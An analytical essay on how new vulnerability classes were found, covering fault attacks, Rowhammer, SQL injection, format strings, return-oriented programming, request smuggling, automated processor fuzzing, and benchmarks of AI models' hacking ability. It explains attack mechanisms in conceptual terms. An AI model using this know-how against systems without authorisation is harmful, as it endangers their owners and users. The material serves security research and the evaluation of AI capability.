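To save energy, a processor runs more slowly and at a lower voltage when it has little to do. If the clock is too fast for the voltage, the next tick can come before a circuit has finished its last step, and the circuit carries on with an old value. Tang, Sethumadhavan and Stolfo (2017), in *CLKscrew*, describe their work as the first security review of this energy-saving feature, which dates from 1994. Using only public information, they studied how software drivers control the hardware on a Nexus 6 phone and found that software could push the processor well past its maker's recommended limits.

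They used this to extract secret keys from TrustZone, a protected area that the phone's operating system should not be able to read, and to load their own code into it. The attacker must already control the kernel. Tang and colleagues stress that the cause is neither a hardware bug nor a software bug, because every part worked as its designers intended. They call it a new class of fault attack, which seems right, since defences such as tough resin over the chip assume that an attacker has to touch the chip.

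Two years later, in *Plundervolt*, Murdock, Oswald and colleagues did something similar to Intel processors by lowering the voltage. They targeted SGX, Intel's system of protected areas called enclaves. SGX encrypts an enclave's memory and checks it for changes, so an attacker who flips bits there only halts the machine. The Plundervolt fault happens inside the processor, before the result reaches memory, so those checks don't detect it.

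"New variant" is a fair grade, but the attack did not follow from reading about CLKscrew. Murdock and colleagues write that it was unclear whether the effect existed on Intel chips, whether anybody could exploit it, or whether the chips had some protection. Intel had not documented the voltage control, so they relied on other people's reverse engineering to find it. They then had to experiment, because too small a voltage change did nothing, too large a change crashed the computer, and chips with the same model number behaved differently. Multiplications failed but additions never did, perhaps because multiplication circuits are longer. They told Intel in June 2019. TechCentral.ie's *Remote hackers can modify CPU voltage to steal secrets from Intel SGX* mentions that others had found the problem independently, as had happened with Meltdown.

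Software could already lower the voltage on the first Intel Core processors, but only an administrator could do so, and on those machines an administrator could read everything anyway. The control became a security problem when Intel started to promise that enclaves would be safe even from the administrator, so not all the years since 1994 count as time when the industry overlooked these attacks.

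### Rowhammer in two steps

It took two groups with different skills to turn Rowhammer, the bit-flipping effect in memory chips described earlier, into an attack. One group measured the effect, and the other worked out how to use it to break into computers.

The first group worked under Onur Mutlu at Carnegie Mellon University. Mutlu (2023) recalls in *Retrospective* that they were studying what goes wrong as memory cells get smaller. They knew from their work on flash memory, the kind used in USB sticks, that reading some cells can disturb others, and they wondered how common this was in DRAM, a computer's main memory. In 2011 and 2012 they built a test rig that gave them direct control over memory chips, and Mutlu and three students spent the summer of 2012 at Intel refining it.

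*Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2014) reported errors in 110 of 129 memory modules from three manufacturers, including every module made in 2012 or 2013. A program with no special privileges could cause the errors on Intel and AMD computers by reading from memory in the right pattern. A similar control program that read only one address caused none, which fitted the paper's explanation that repeatedly opening and closing a row of memory causes the errors.

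People in the industry already knew about the problem. Manufacturers had dealt with interference between memory cells since the first commercial DRAM chip, and in 2012 Intel applied for several patents that mention "row hammer". The earliest became public only while the paper was under review. One conference rejected the paper in 2013, and another accepted it the next year with two of the six reviewers still opposed.

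Kim and colleagues also predicted the attack, writing that with some engineering effort a malicious program might corrupt other programs or even take over the computer. They left developing it to future research because they wanted to understand and prevent the errors.

Seaborn and Dullien (2015) took up that suggestion on the blog of Google's Project Zero. Mark Seaborn built and broke sandboxes, which are programs that confine other programs, and Thomas Dullien was a reverse engineer. They saw bit flips on 15 of the 29 laptops they tested. They also noticed that a bit that flips once tends to flip again, so an attacker can look for a useful one beforehand. One of their attacks escaped from a sandbox that Seaborn had worked on, which checked a program's instructions before running them and relied on them staying the same afterward. The other attack gave an ordinary program control of a whole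 Linux computer.

The attack appeared less than a year after the paper, but until then most people who knew of the effect thought of it as a reliability problem. The abstract for the 2015 Black Hat talk *Exploiting the DRAM Rowhammer Bug to Gain Kernel Privileges* suggests that an attack seemed impractical because it depended on chance. Seaborn and Dullien think that memory makers may have reasoned the same way, and that more openness from the industry might have exposed the danger sooner. Security researchers had less excuse, because in 2003 Sudhakar Govindavajhala and Andrew Appel had shown how random bit flips could let a program break out of a Java virtual machine, which is another kind of sandbox.

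The gap shows that somebody can find, measure and publish the cause of a new class without anyone treating it as a vulnerability. A reliability engineer wants to know how often an error occurs in normal use, whereas an attacker can arrange abnormal use and repeat it for hours. The two stages also required different work. Mutlu's group needed a purpose-built rig, but Seaborn and Dullien started from a published paper and used laptops they already had.

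Some early fixes looked better than they were. Dullien flipped a bit on one laptop in less than five minutes, then installed the maker's latest firmware. The problem seemed to be gone at first, but bits flipped again after almost 40 minutes. Seaborn and Dullien warned that "testing can show that a machine is vulnerable, but not that it is invulnerable". Memory makers later advertised new chips as free of Rowhammer, but Mutlu describes how his group and others broke the built-in protection in 2020.

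### SQL injection

Jeff Forristal, who wrote as Rain Forest Puppy, came across SQL injection in December 1998 while writing about how to break into Windows NT servers (Kerner, 2013, *How Was SQL Injection Discovered?*). Many websites then ran on simple Microsoft Access databases, and few used full database servers. Forristal noticed that a visitor could rewrite a site's database commands. He told Kerner that "there were no real security properties fronting a database".

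Forristal needed only a web server and curiosity to find SQL injection. His article came out on Christmas Day 1998 in the hacker magazine Phrack, and eWeek's *An Unpleasant Anniversary* (2009) says people believe it to be the first public mention of the technique. Forristal wrote in the article that Microsoft did not consider SQL injection a problem. Tom Cross, who managed a research team at IBM, told eWeek that criminals had learned to use it broadly only in the previous year or so, about a decade after Forristal described it.

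### Format strings and the first fuzzer

Programmers at Bell Labs, where Unix began, knew early on that strange input could crash their programs. McVoy (2022), on a Unix history mailing list, quotes Douglas McIlroy's memory of a demonstration by Dennis Ritchie, one of the system's creators. Ritchie fed a single line of 2,000 characters to every program in the main directory, and many crashed. McIlroy recalls that nobody was surprised or moved to fix the programs, because people believed no real input would look like that.

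The first fuzzing study began after random characters accidentally crashed several standard programs. One of the three researchers was connected to his workstation from home on a stormy night, and rain on the telephone line added the characters to what he typed. In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) then fed random characters to 88 programs on seven versions of Unix. Between a quarter and a third of the programs failed on each version.

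Some of these failures came from format string flaws, years before attackers widely used them (Trail of Bits, *Fuzzing Like It's 1989*, 2018). In one case, the Unix command shell passed text the user had typed to a printing function as formatting instructions. The researchers who found the crash understood its cause. They were also thinking about security, since they noted that another of their bugs came from the same programming practice as a hole used by the Internet worm of 1988. But their oracle counted a program as faulty only if it crashed or hung, and a crash did not show that this mistake could do anything worse.

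A format string bug may let an attacker take control of a program, because one little-used formatting instruction writes to memory. In 1999 Tymm Twillman published an attack of this kind on the file server ProFTPD. A similar attack on the more popular WU-FTPD followed in 2000, and within months people had found the same mistake in many other programs. Automated testing had produced an example about ten years before anyone recognised the class.

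### Return-oriented programming

Return-oriented programming is a technique for exploiting flaws, not a flaw itself, but it defeated an assumption that defenders had built into processors and operating systems. A typical attack in the 1990s overflowed a buffer with the attacker's own instructions and got the program to run them. Defenders responded by marking some areas of memory as data only, so the processor would not run anything stored there.

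In 1997 a researcher who wrote as Solar Designer had already shown that an attacker could get around this by making the program call a function from its own standard library, which the processor would still run. Others learned to chain several calls together, and in 2005 Sebastian Krahmer used short fragments of library code to set up the calls. Many people still thought the danger was limited, because the attacker could apparently call only whole functions, one after another, and a vendor could remove the most dangerous ones from the library.

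In 2007 Hovav Shacham showed that the attacker does not need to call any functions, so removing functions would not stop the attack. He wrote a program to search a standard library for usable fragments a few instructions long, and from these he assembled a set that can carry out any computation. His construction used a quirk of Intel-type processors, but a year later he and several colleagues did the same on a processor design without it.

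Earlier researchers had published nearly all the parts of Shacham's technique. He added the general claim and a construction to support it. The search program helped only after he had decided what to search for.

### Request smuggling

A request to a large website usually passes through at least two servers. Requests from different visitors can arrive in one continuous stream, so each server must decide where one request ends and the next begins. If the servers use different rules, the second may read the end of one visitor's request as the start of the next visitor's. Request smuggling exploits this disagreement to insert text in front of another visitor's request. Each server may look fine when tested alone.

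Chaim Linhart, Amit Klein, Ronen Heled and Steve Orrin, of the security company Watchfire, described HTTP request smuggling in 2005. The attack exploits disagreements between servers about where one web request ends and the next begins. The rules for web requests had been public since the 1990s, and Klein had published a related attack on server responses, HTTP response splitting, the year before. The work required closely studying how different products interpreted those rules, then testing the products in pairs.

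Then most people lost interest. James Kettle of PortSwigger, a maker of web security tools, revived the attack in 2019 and used it against several large sites, including PayPal. He wrote that testers had avoided it for years because of its reputation for being difficult and harming bystanders, and that websites had meanwhile become more exposed. He also developed a safer way to test for it, and was still publishing on the subject in 2026.

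Even specialists can evidently stop using a published class. An AI auditor trained on the old papers might avoid that mistake, but it would have had to notice that an attack tried on the web in 2005 had become more dangerous by 2019.

### Comparing the cases

"Delay" here means the time between the last essential ingredient becoming available and the first public description of the attack. The figures are rough because it is often debatable which ingredient came last.

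| Case | Route | Ingredients already public? | Physical experiment needed? | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking cipher machine (1940s) | Anomaly noticed | Yes | Yes, with an oscilloscope | About 40 before the public knew |
| Cache covert channel (about 1991) | Manual reading, for a compulsory audit | Yes | Timing on a computer | About 18 |
| Timing attack on keys (1996) | Theory | Yes | Timing on a computer | 18 |
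| Power analysis (1999) | Theory | Yes | Yes, with measuring equipment | 3 |
| Cache attacks on ciphers (2002–2006) | Idea moved between fields | Yes | Timing on a computer | Up to 14 |
| Spectre and Meltdown (2018) | Manual reading | Yes | Tests on ordinary computers | About 11 |
| AMD memory controllers (2026) | Manual reading | Yes | Tests on ordinary computers | About 15 |
| Faulty RSA signatures (1996) | Theory | Yes | No | 14 |
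| Faults against DES (1996) | Idea moved between fields | Yes | No | Less than 1 |
| Rowhammer, the errors (2014) | Idea moved between fields | Partly | Yes, with a purpose-built rig | About 2 |
| Rowhammer, the attack (2015) | Idea moved between fields | Yes | Tests on ordinary laptops | Less than 1 |
| CLKscrew (2017) | Manual reading | Yes | Tests on a phone | Up to 21 |
| Plundervolt (2019) | Idea moved between fields | Yes, after reverse engineering | Tests on ordinary computers | 2 |
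| SQL injection (1998) | Manual reading | Yes | No | A few |
| Format strings (about 2000) | Automated search, but people recognised the class | Yes | No | About 10 |
| Return-oriented programming (2007) | Theory, with an automated search for parts | Yes | No | 2 to 10 |
| Request smuggling (2005) | Manual reading | Yes | No | About 8, then 14 until its revival |

Seventeen cases from about eighty years are a small, non-random sample. They are famous successes with good records, so the proportions are not evidence of how new classes are usually found. The cases are also not independent. Kocher had a part in three of them, and Shamir and Gruss in two each, so some of what the cases share may just be the habits of a few people.

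The column on public ingredients shows that discovery was possible, but hindsight also makes it look easier than it was. Once an attack is known, it is easy to pick out the three or four earlier papers that it needed. Nobody counts the many other combinations of papers that would have led nowhere, and a researcher in 1995 or 2015 could not have known in advance which combination would work.

The cases fall into three groups by what the finder needed. Six required only text, reasoning and at most some running software: the two fault attacks of 1996, SQL injection, format strings, return-oriented programming and request smuggling. An AI auditor with ordinary tools has everything those finders had. Eight more required a real computer or phone to test on, but no laboratory. An AI system could run such tests if somebody gave it the machine, though a test could mislead it, as happened to Fogh with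 Meltdown. It would still need to run them, because the Plundervolt group could not have learned from reading alone which calculations would fail.

Only the remaining three cases (the cipher machine, power analysis and the measurement of Rowhammer) needed instruments. Two of them opened new families of attack because they revealed something about the hardware that its designers did not know or had not published. A system that works only from manuals and source code would have had little evidence of this, since those describe how the hardware should behave.

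Automated search appears in only two of the seventeen cases. In one, it found a flaw whose importance nobody recognized at the time. In the other, it collected parts for an idea that a person already had. Researchers had far less computing power for most of this period, so these cases are weak evidence about what automated search can do now. Still, in both cases people supplied the step that made the result a new kind of attack.

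## What fuzzers and automated processor tests have found

Fuzzing began as an experiment on 88 Unix programs and is now routine. Researchers have since built similar tools for processors. Most of these tools use no language model, so their record is a baseline for judging AI auditors.

### How a coverage-guided fuzzer works

The fuzzer of 1989 learned nothing from one attempt to the next. Most modern fuzzers are coverage-guided, which means that they record which parts of a program each input reaches and use the record to choose what to try next. They work in a cycle:

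1. Generate. The fuzzer starts with a few sample inputs, such as small pictures for a program that opens image files.
2. Run. It feeds an input to the program.
3. Observe. It records which parts of the program ran, and the oracle checks whether anything went wrong.
4. Keep. If the input reached a part of the program that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer saves it.
5. Mutate. It makes small random changes to saved inputs, for example by flipping bits or splicing two inputs together, and runs the results.

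Keeping the useful inputs greatly reduces the number of attempts a fuzzer needs. Suppose a program opens a file only if the first four bytes match a fixed signature, and checks them one at a time. A byte has 256 possible values, so blind guessing would take about 4.3 billion attempts on average. A fuzzer with coverage guidance detects a correct first byte immediately, because the program moves on to check the second. The fuzzer keeps that input and works on the next byte. If it tries each value once in each position, it needs at most 1,024 attempts.

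Coverage only guides the search, and the oracle determines what counts as a find. Heartbleed made servers leak the contents of their memory while running normally, so a fuzzer that checked only for crashes would have reported nothing. In 2012 Google engineers published AddressSanitizer, which checks a program's memory accesses and stops the program when it reads or writes where it shouldn't. In 2015 the journalist Hanno Böck combined it with a standard fuzzer and found Heartbleed within hours, because the leak now caused a crash.

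Whoever writes such a check must know what kind of misbehaviour to look for. Jazzer, a fuzzer for Java programs, has checks for SQL injection and path traversal because people had already described both. Without a check, a flaw looks like normal behaviour unless it crashes the program, as some of the format string flaws did in 1989.

### What OSS-Fuzz has found

Google has run fuzzers continuously on open-source software since 2016 through its free service OSS-Fuzz. By May 2025 the service had helped fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects, according to *OSS-Fuzz Delivers Continuous Fuzzing for 1,000+ OSS Projects*. Six months earlier, Infosecurity Magazine's *Google OSS-Fuzz Harnesses AI to Expose 26 Hidden Security Vulnerabilities* had put the number of vulnerabilities at over 11,000. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) gives Google's more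 recent figure less precisely, as "tens of thousands of bugs".

Most of the published detail concerns memory errors. FuzzingBrain, an AI-assisted fuzzing project, sorted 62 flaws it had reported, 43 of them confirmed by developers. The largest groups were overflows in the heap (memory that a program requests as it runs), attempts to use an empty pointer, and failures to release memory. A few were path traversals or decompression bombs (small files that expand until they exhaust a computer's memory). All the types FuzzingBrain listed are known classes of vulnerability.

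Language models have written fuzz targets for OSS-Fuzz since 2023. These are small programs that pass a fuzzer's input to the software being tested. In November 2024 Google announced 26 vulnerabilities found this way, and SC Media reports that most were out-of-bounds reads, the same kind of error as Heartbleed. One was a flaw in OpenSSL that had probably been there for two decades. According to The Hacker News (2024), Google said that the existing human-written targets could not have found it. The new targets reached 370,000 more lines of code, but the oracle still checked for the same kinds of error, so the vulnerabilities are new instances of known classes.

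Google also warned that a line of code can run without failing and still contain a bug, because the bug may appear only with particular data or settings. This is separate from the statistical question of how much one can conclude from a fuzzing run that finds no bugs.

A narrow oracle produces few false alarms. Kilian and Ingram complain that AI agents that scan code often produce many, whereas OSS-Fuzz has almost none, because each report comes with an input that makes the program fail. Since July 2026 the service has passed these failures to CodeMender, an AI agent from Google DeepMind that looks for the cause and writes a repair. So far this covers only memory errors in C and C++ programs.

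### Comparing runs that should agree

A processor that leaks data usually still computes the right answer, so there is no crash to detect. Testers can instead run the same program in two ways that should give the same result.

Tavis Ormandy, a Google researcher, used such a comparison to find the flaw he describes in *Zenbleed*. He ran short random programs on a processor, then ran them again with pauses that made each instruction finish before the next began. On AMD's Zen 2 chips, the results sometimes differed. After a wrong guess, the chip could incorrectly restore a register, a small store for the numbers it is working on. The register then contained leftover data from another program. Hasnain (2023), a blogger, quotes Ormandy's estimate that an attacker could read about 30 kb per core each second, enough to watch for passwords as people log in.

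By 2023, researchers already knew that processors could leak leftover data after a wrong guess. Zenbleed was a new variant because the data appeared directly in a register, where an attacker could read it without a side channel. It was found on one generation of chips.

RISC-V is an open instruction set, so processors that implement it should respond to the same instructions in the same way. CISPA researchers built a fuzzer called RISCVuzz to look for differences between chips from different makers, and in 2024 they announced a flaw they named GhostWrite. On two processor designs from T-Head, a subsidiary of Alibaba, some instructions wrote directly to physical memory, bypassing the step that isolates programs from each other.

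According to *GhostWrite, a Serious Flaw in the T-Head XuanTie C910 and C920 Cores*, any program could read or change all of an affected computer's memory, and the only remedy was to disable about half of the processor's functions. CISPA reported two further flaws in other T-Head designs, one of which had no workable remedy. GhostWrite is extremely serious but not very new, because it is a missing access check in hardware instead of software.

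Neither comparison would have exposed Spectre, because it leaves the results of a computation unchanged and nearly all fast processors had the flaw.

### Searching for timing differences

Other tools look directly for side channels. In *Medusa* (2020), Moghimi, Lipp and colleagues started from a group of attacks announced the year before, in which a processor briefly hands a program leftover data from its internal buffers. Their tool, Transynther, randomly recombined parts of these attacks and of Meltdown, then checked which combinations still leaked. It found versions that affect only certain memory operations, such as fast copying of text. The researchers developed one of these into an attack, also called Medusa, and used it to recover RSA keys. Because Transynther only recombined parts of known attacks, its finds are almost by definition new variants of those attacks.

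*Osiris* (Weber, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2021) starts from a more general pattern that many timing attacks share. One instruction puts part of the processor into a known state, a second may change that state, and the tool times a third. If the third takes noticeably longer or shorter when the second has run, there may be a side channel. One of the chips tested had 3,377 usable instructions, or about 38.5 billion combinations of three, and Osiris could try them all in nearly five days.

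On one Intel laptop chip, Osiris reported 68,597 combinations, which automatic sorting reduced to 16 groups for people to examine. Over 21 days, the tool rediscovered two known side channels and found four new ones on Intel and AMD chips. One of the new channels uses the processor's random-number generator and let two virtual machines in Amazon's cloud exchange about 95 bits a second without using the cache.

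The most useful attack in the paper took further work by people. Osiris had found that a certain kind of write instruction pushes data out of the cache. The researchers tested by hand whether this also worked on kernel memory. It didn't, but they noticed a side effect that revealed where the kernel was in memory, even on new Intel chips with all known defences switched on.

Weber and colleagues also checked twelve known timing channels against Osiris's design and concluded that it could find only five. The others need several instructions in one step, particular memory addresses, or two programs running side by side. The new channels are best graded as variants, because they all reveal a processor's internal state through timing, as earlier ones did.

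*AutoCAT*, by Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2023), used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward. The program played a guessing game, mainly on a simulated cache. It could read from memory, let a victim program run, and then guess the victim's secret, and it earned a reward for guessing correctly. It worked out known cache attacks without having seen them and found a new attack sequence, which the researchers named StealthyStreamline. On real processors, StealthyStreamline avoided one method of detection and leaked data up to 71 percent faster than comparable earlier attacks.

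AutoCAT comes closer than a fuzzer to inventing an attack, because it learned a strategy over many moves. But the game allowed only cache operations, so every winning strategy was a cache attack, including StealthyStreamline, which is a new combination within that known class.

### Testing a processor against a leakage contract

A leakage contract is a written statement of what a processor may reveal to someone observing it from outside. A doctor's surgery might have a similar policy that lets people in the street learn when a patient arrives and which room she uses, but not what is wrong with her. An inspector could test the policy by sending in two actors on different days, at the same hour and to the same room, one with a cough and one with a sore wrist. Nobody outside should be able to tell the visits apart. If the lamp over the front door dims during only one visit because someone has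 switched on an X-ray machine, the surgery reveals more than the policy allows.

The inspector does not have to know that the surgery owns an X-ray machine, but she does have to be watching the lamp.

For a processor, the contract might allow an observer to learn which memory addresses a program uses, but not the values stored there. The tester generates a random program and two sets of data that make the program use the same addresses. It runs the program on the real chip with each set and checks the cache after each run. If the cache differs between the two runs, the chip has broken the contract.

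In symbols, let C(p, x) be everything the contract allows an observer to learn when program p runs on data x. Let H(p, x, s) be what an observer can measure on the real chip if it starts in internal state s. The chip complies if, for every program p, every pair x and y, and every state s:

C(p, x) = C(p, y) implies H(p, x, s) = H(p, y, s)

The tester compares contract predictions with each other and hardware measurements with each other, so it needs no model of the chip's internal workings. It can prove a violation with a single counterexample, but it cannot prove compliance, however many tests the chip passes. A mathematical proof could show compliance, but *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (2026) notes that current methods cannot handle complex commercial processors.

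*Revizor* (Oleksenko, Fetzer and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to two generations of Intel chips. Under the strictest contract, speculation was to reveal nothing. Within a few minutes the tool found a violation, which turned out to be the original form of Spectre. The researchers then loosened the contract to permit that leak, so the tool would stop reporting it, and found another known form on a chip with the relevant patch switched off. When they permitted both, they found a minor new variant. The tool also rediscovered leaks of buffer data. On an ordinary desktop computer, it took less than two hours on average to find each of the main known leaks.

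Oleksenko and colleagues explain that this was quick because a leak usually shows up in many different programs and the tester has to find only one of them. Their result suggests that the time needed to search was not what kept Spectre hidden until 2018. But the test does not fairly recreate the situation before 2018, because the researchers already knew about Spectre and designed the generator to favour instruction patterns likely to make a processor speculate.

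Revizor also showed that, on one of the Intel chips, a write can change the cache before the processor has confirmed that the write should happen. Some published defences assume that this cannot happen.

Such a tool can test only what its contract covers. Early contracts ignored exceptions, the errors a processor raises when a program attempts something forbidden, although Meltdown depends on them. Hofmann, Vannacci and colleagues wrote the first contracts for exceptions in 2023 and then found more leaks, including one on AMD chips that exposed data left over from earlier divisions after a program divided by zero.

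### The Transient Scheduler Attacks

The strongest result so far came when Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues (2025) extended Revizor to test the boundaries between programs. *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* bases its tests on a guarantee that virtual machines and operating systems are already meant to provide, that an attacker learns nothing about the victim on the other side of the boundary. The researchers tested three Intel and three AMD processors for a total of 88 machine-days, with almost 30 million random programs and more than 20 billion measurements.

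The tool detected all six known leaks that could occur in the test conditions and four new ones. It raised only two false alarms. When the researchers repeated the successful tests with different random programs, the tool missed the leak 4 percent of the time.

Two of the new leaks were serious. On a recent AMD chip, one virtual machine could work out another's data bit by bit if that data was in the cache. An ordinary program could also work out what the kernel had recently written to memory. The other two let programs read harmless settings that should have been inaccessible to them. These are new instances of a known class, although AMD had said its chips were not vulnerable to it.

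The researchers reported the leaks in June 2024 and write in their paper that they still do not know the root cause of the leak between virtual machines. AMD, which has the chip's design, explained it in its *Technical Guidance for Mitigating Transient Scheduler Attacks* (2025). The processor sometimes predicts that a read from memory will finish quickly and starts the next steps before it has the right data. Those steps use leftover data until the processor detects the error and repeats the read. AMD calls this a false completion.

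The leftover data can't change the cache, so a Spectre attack can't extract secrets in the usual way. The data does affect how long other instructions take. Oleksenko and colleagues measured only the cache, but some of their random programs contained a race in which a small change in timing decided whether a later read went ahead. That read left a trace in the cache, so the tool found a leak that its cache measurements could not have detected directly.

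AMD describes the attacks as "a new class of speculative side channels", and that seems right, though speculative side channels in general were already known. Nobody had published the cause, and existing defences did not stop the attacks, so AMD had to change both its processors' internal code and its advice to operating-system makers. AMD also had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem's novelty, and in the dispute over floating-point value injection it argued for the less novel label. The evidence that the flaw recurs is weaker, because the sixteen chip versions AMD lists, for laptops as well as servers, all belong to one processor family.

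### Testing with less human guidance

Two tools from 2026 reduce what people must write in advance. *TREVEX* needs no contract, and looks for data that passes from one program to another while the processor is executing instructions ahead of time. It was the first fuzzer to detect Downfall, which Google (2023) announced as a leak affecting six generations of Intel processors. It also found a new instance of floating-point value injection, a problem already known on AMD chips, in chips from the Chinese manufacturer Zhaoxin.

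The main new find in *TREVEX* was the leak from AMD's floating-point division circuit, a close variant of the 2023 division leak. *TREVEX* reports that even a malicious website could use it to obtain data from the operating system, but AMD thinks the practical risk is limited because privileged software seldom uses floating-point arithmetic.

The other tool, MALCOS, writes the contract itself (Moreno Sánchez, Patrignani and colleagues, *Automated Template-free Synthesis of Instruction-Centric Leakage Contracts for Black-Box CPUs*, 2026). It starts with an empty contract, meaning that the processor reveals nothing, and uses existing testers such as Revizor to look for violations. Each time they find one, MALCOS adds a clause that describes the leak, until they find no more.

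MALCOS also uses pairs of runs that look the same to an observer, to avoid clauses that overstate what a chip reveals. For example, if a chip saves space by treating zero specially, an observer can tell a run with 0 from a run with 1, but not a run with 1 from a run with 2. The correct clause is then that the chip reveals whether a value is zero, not the value itself.

Earlier tools needed people to supply a template for the clauses. If the template mentioned only zero, the tool could not describe a chip that also takes a shortcut when multiplying by 1. MALCOS avoids this problem, but its language for clauses still can't describe some leaks, such as those that depend on several instructions together. MALCOS also tests only code that runs without special privileges.

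Moreno Sánchez and colleagues tried MALCOS on four Intel and two ARM processors, with 260 million test runs on each Intel chip. The finished contracts described well-known leaks, such as those of memory addresses and the path a program takes, and no new ones. MALCOS guarantees only that a contract covers every leak seen during testing.

### How much of the discovery was automatic

| Tool or find | What people specified in advance | New result | Grade |
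|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz (since 2016) | Checks for crashes and memory errors | Over 13,000 vulnerabilities by May 2025 | New instances |
| Transynther (2020) | Parts of known attacks | Medusa | New variant |
| Osiris (2021) | A three-step timing pattern | Four side channels | New variants |
| Revizor (2021) | Contracts for speculation | A minor form of Spectre | New variant |
| AutoCAT (2023) | The rules of a cache guessing game | StealthyStreamline | New combination |
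| Zenbleed (2023) | A comparison with a slowed-down run | Leftover data in registers | New variant |
| GhostWrite (2024) | A comparison between makers' chips | Unchecked access to memory | New instance |
| Transient Scheduler Attacks (2025) | A rule that nothing crosses a boundary | Timing leaks from false completions | New class within a known family |
| TREVEX (2026) | Signs of data in the wrong place | Leaks on AMD and Zhaoxin chips | New variants and instances |
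| MALCOS (2026) | A language for describing leaks | None | None |

Only one row of this table, the Transient Scheduler Attacks, supports the claim that machines found new classes of vulnerability here before language models did. It is good evidence, because random programs exposed the leaks and the people who ran them could not explain the most serious one.

People had first written the contract, supplied the instruction set and built the measurement, but the contract and the instruction set do little to weaken the claim. The contract's rule that one virtual machine's data must not leak to another describes what virtual machines are for. The list of instructions comes from public documentation. Neither contains any hint about false completions.

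A better objection is that the measurement came from years of human work on cache attacks, as did the choice of where to look. Oleksenko and colleagues tested three groups of conditions, each chosen because at least one known leak could occur there. The leak from the kernel appeared in the same conditions that expose Meltdown. People had therefore directed the search to a promising area, though they did not know what it would find.

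The tool produced a program and some data that broke the rule, but researchers also had to confirm that the leak was real, find out what an attacker could do with it, and report it. AMD then identified the cause and recognised two of the leaks as members of one class. People and tools had divided the work in much the same way for format strings, but recognising that those bugs mattered took ten years, whereas a violation of an isolation contract is a security problem by definition.

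The claim holds in a limited form. Automated search produced the first examples of a new class, and people recognised it as one. None of these tools found a new family of vulnerabilities, and they could hardly have done so, because people had already decided what to measure. When Kocher and his colleagues attacked smart cards through their power consumption, much of the discovery was realising that the current was worth recording. A tester that monitors only the cache would have missed that weakness.

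Language models now do part of the measuring. In *ProcReverser* (Lyu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), AI agents design and run their own experiments to work out how an unfamiliar processor behaves. But people chose the 26 questions the agents had to answer, basing them on the conditions that known Spectre attacks need.

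## What benchmarks and hacking contests measure

Most tests of hacking skill define the right answer in advance, as a flaw that people planted or had already found. This makes it easy to compare two AI auditors' scores, but hard to tell whether either model could find a new class of vulnerability.

### Capture the flag

In a capture-the-flag contest (CTF), the organisers build a small system with a deliberate flaw and hide a string of text, the flag, where only someone who exploits the flaw can read it. For example, a website might give private files to anyone who sends a specially written request, with the flag in one of the files. The contestant submits the string and a computer checks it. Human hackers have practised on such puzzles for decades, and the automatic scoring makes them suitable for testing AI models too.

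Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has a suite of 96 short tasks of this kind. According to the institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it uses 70 of them to compare models over time, including 18 for people with a technical background but little security experience and 8 that require ten or more years in the field.

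No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 percent of its attempts a year later. The suite is now close to saturated, meaning the best models score so high that it can barely distinguish them. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes six tasks that would take a human expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a tight limit on how much text it could process. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth every time once the institute lifted the limit.

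These scores are little evidence of whether AI auditors can discover new classes of vulnerability. Whoever designs a capture-the-flag (CTF) task has to know how to build the flaw, so a contestant usually needs to recognise a kind of mistake that somebody has already described.

The institute also builds ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model has to take over in many steps. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version finished it in 6 of 10.

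The newest range, Zero Energy, comes closer to real discovery because its builders did not deliberately plant a way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. It also cautions that the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the model a head start.

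Even so, the models found routes that the network's builders had not intended. Such a route can still consist entirely of familiar mistakes, such as a reused password or a server with too many permissions. Zero Energy is good evidence that models can find unknown instances of such mistakes and link them. To show a new class of vulnerability, somebody would have to examine each step and find a cause that nobody had described.

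### Known flaws in real programs

Other benchmarks use real software. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,507 flaws from 188 projects, all of which Google's OSS-Fuzz service had found and developers had since repaired. In the main task, an agent gets the unrepaired code and a short description of the flaw, often with its type and rough location. It must produce an input that crashes the unrepaired version but not the repaired one. Easier versions of the task also show the agent where the program crashed or how the developers fixed the flaw, and a harder one omits the description.

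The best result in the CyberGym paper was 22 percent, from GPT-5. That score is from 2025 and is a poor guide to what current models can do. Anthropic and other developers now use CyberGym to test new models.

The agents also found 34 previously unreported flaws. Most came from an open-ended search of 431 projects, and some turned up by accident while an agent was trying to reproduce a different flaw. CyberGym detects flaws with the same kind of automatic memory-error check that many fuzzers use, so the new flaws are instances of known classes.

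*CyberGym* gives agents a description of the flaw, which a real auditor does not have. In *CyberGym-E2E*, Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026) ask an agent to find a flaw, prove it with an input, and repair it. They use 920 flaws from 139 projects. The typical project has about 600,000 lines of code, and the typical repair changes seven lines. They report that agents are good at writing repairs but still have difficulty finding and proving the flaws.

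DARPA, the American defence research agency, tested both finding and repairing flaws in a contest, the AI Cyber Challenge. Teams entered systems that had to work without human help on widely used open-source programs written in C and Java. In the final, in August 2025, the systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. To prove a flaw, a system generally had to supply an input that triggered a check for a known kind of error, so these 18 are almost certainly new instances of known kinds too.

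### How much naming the class helps

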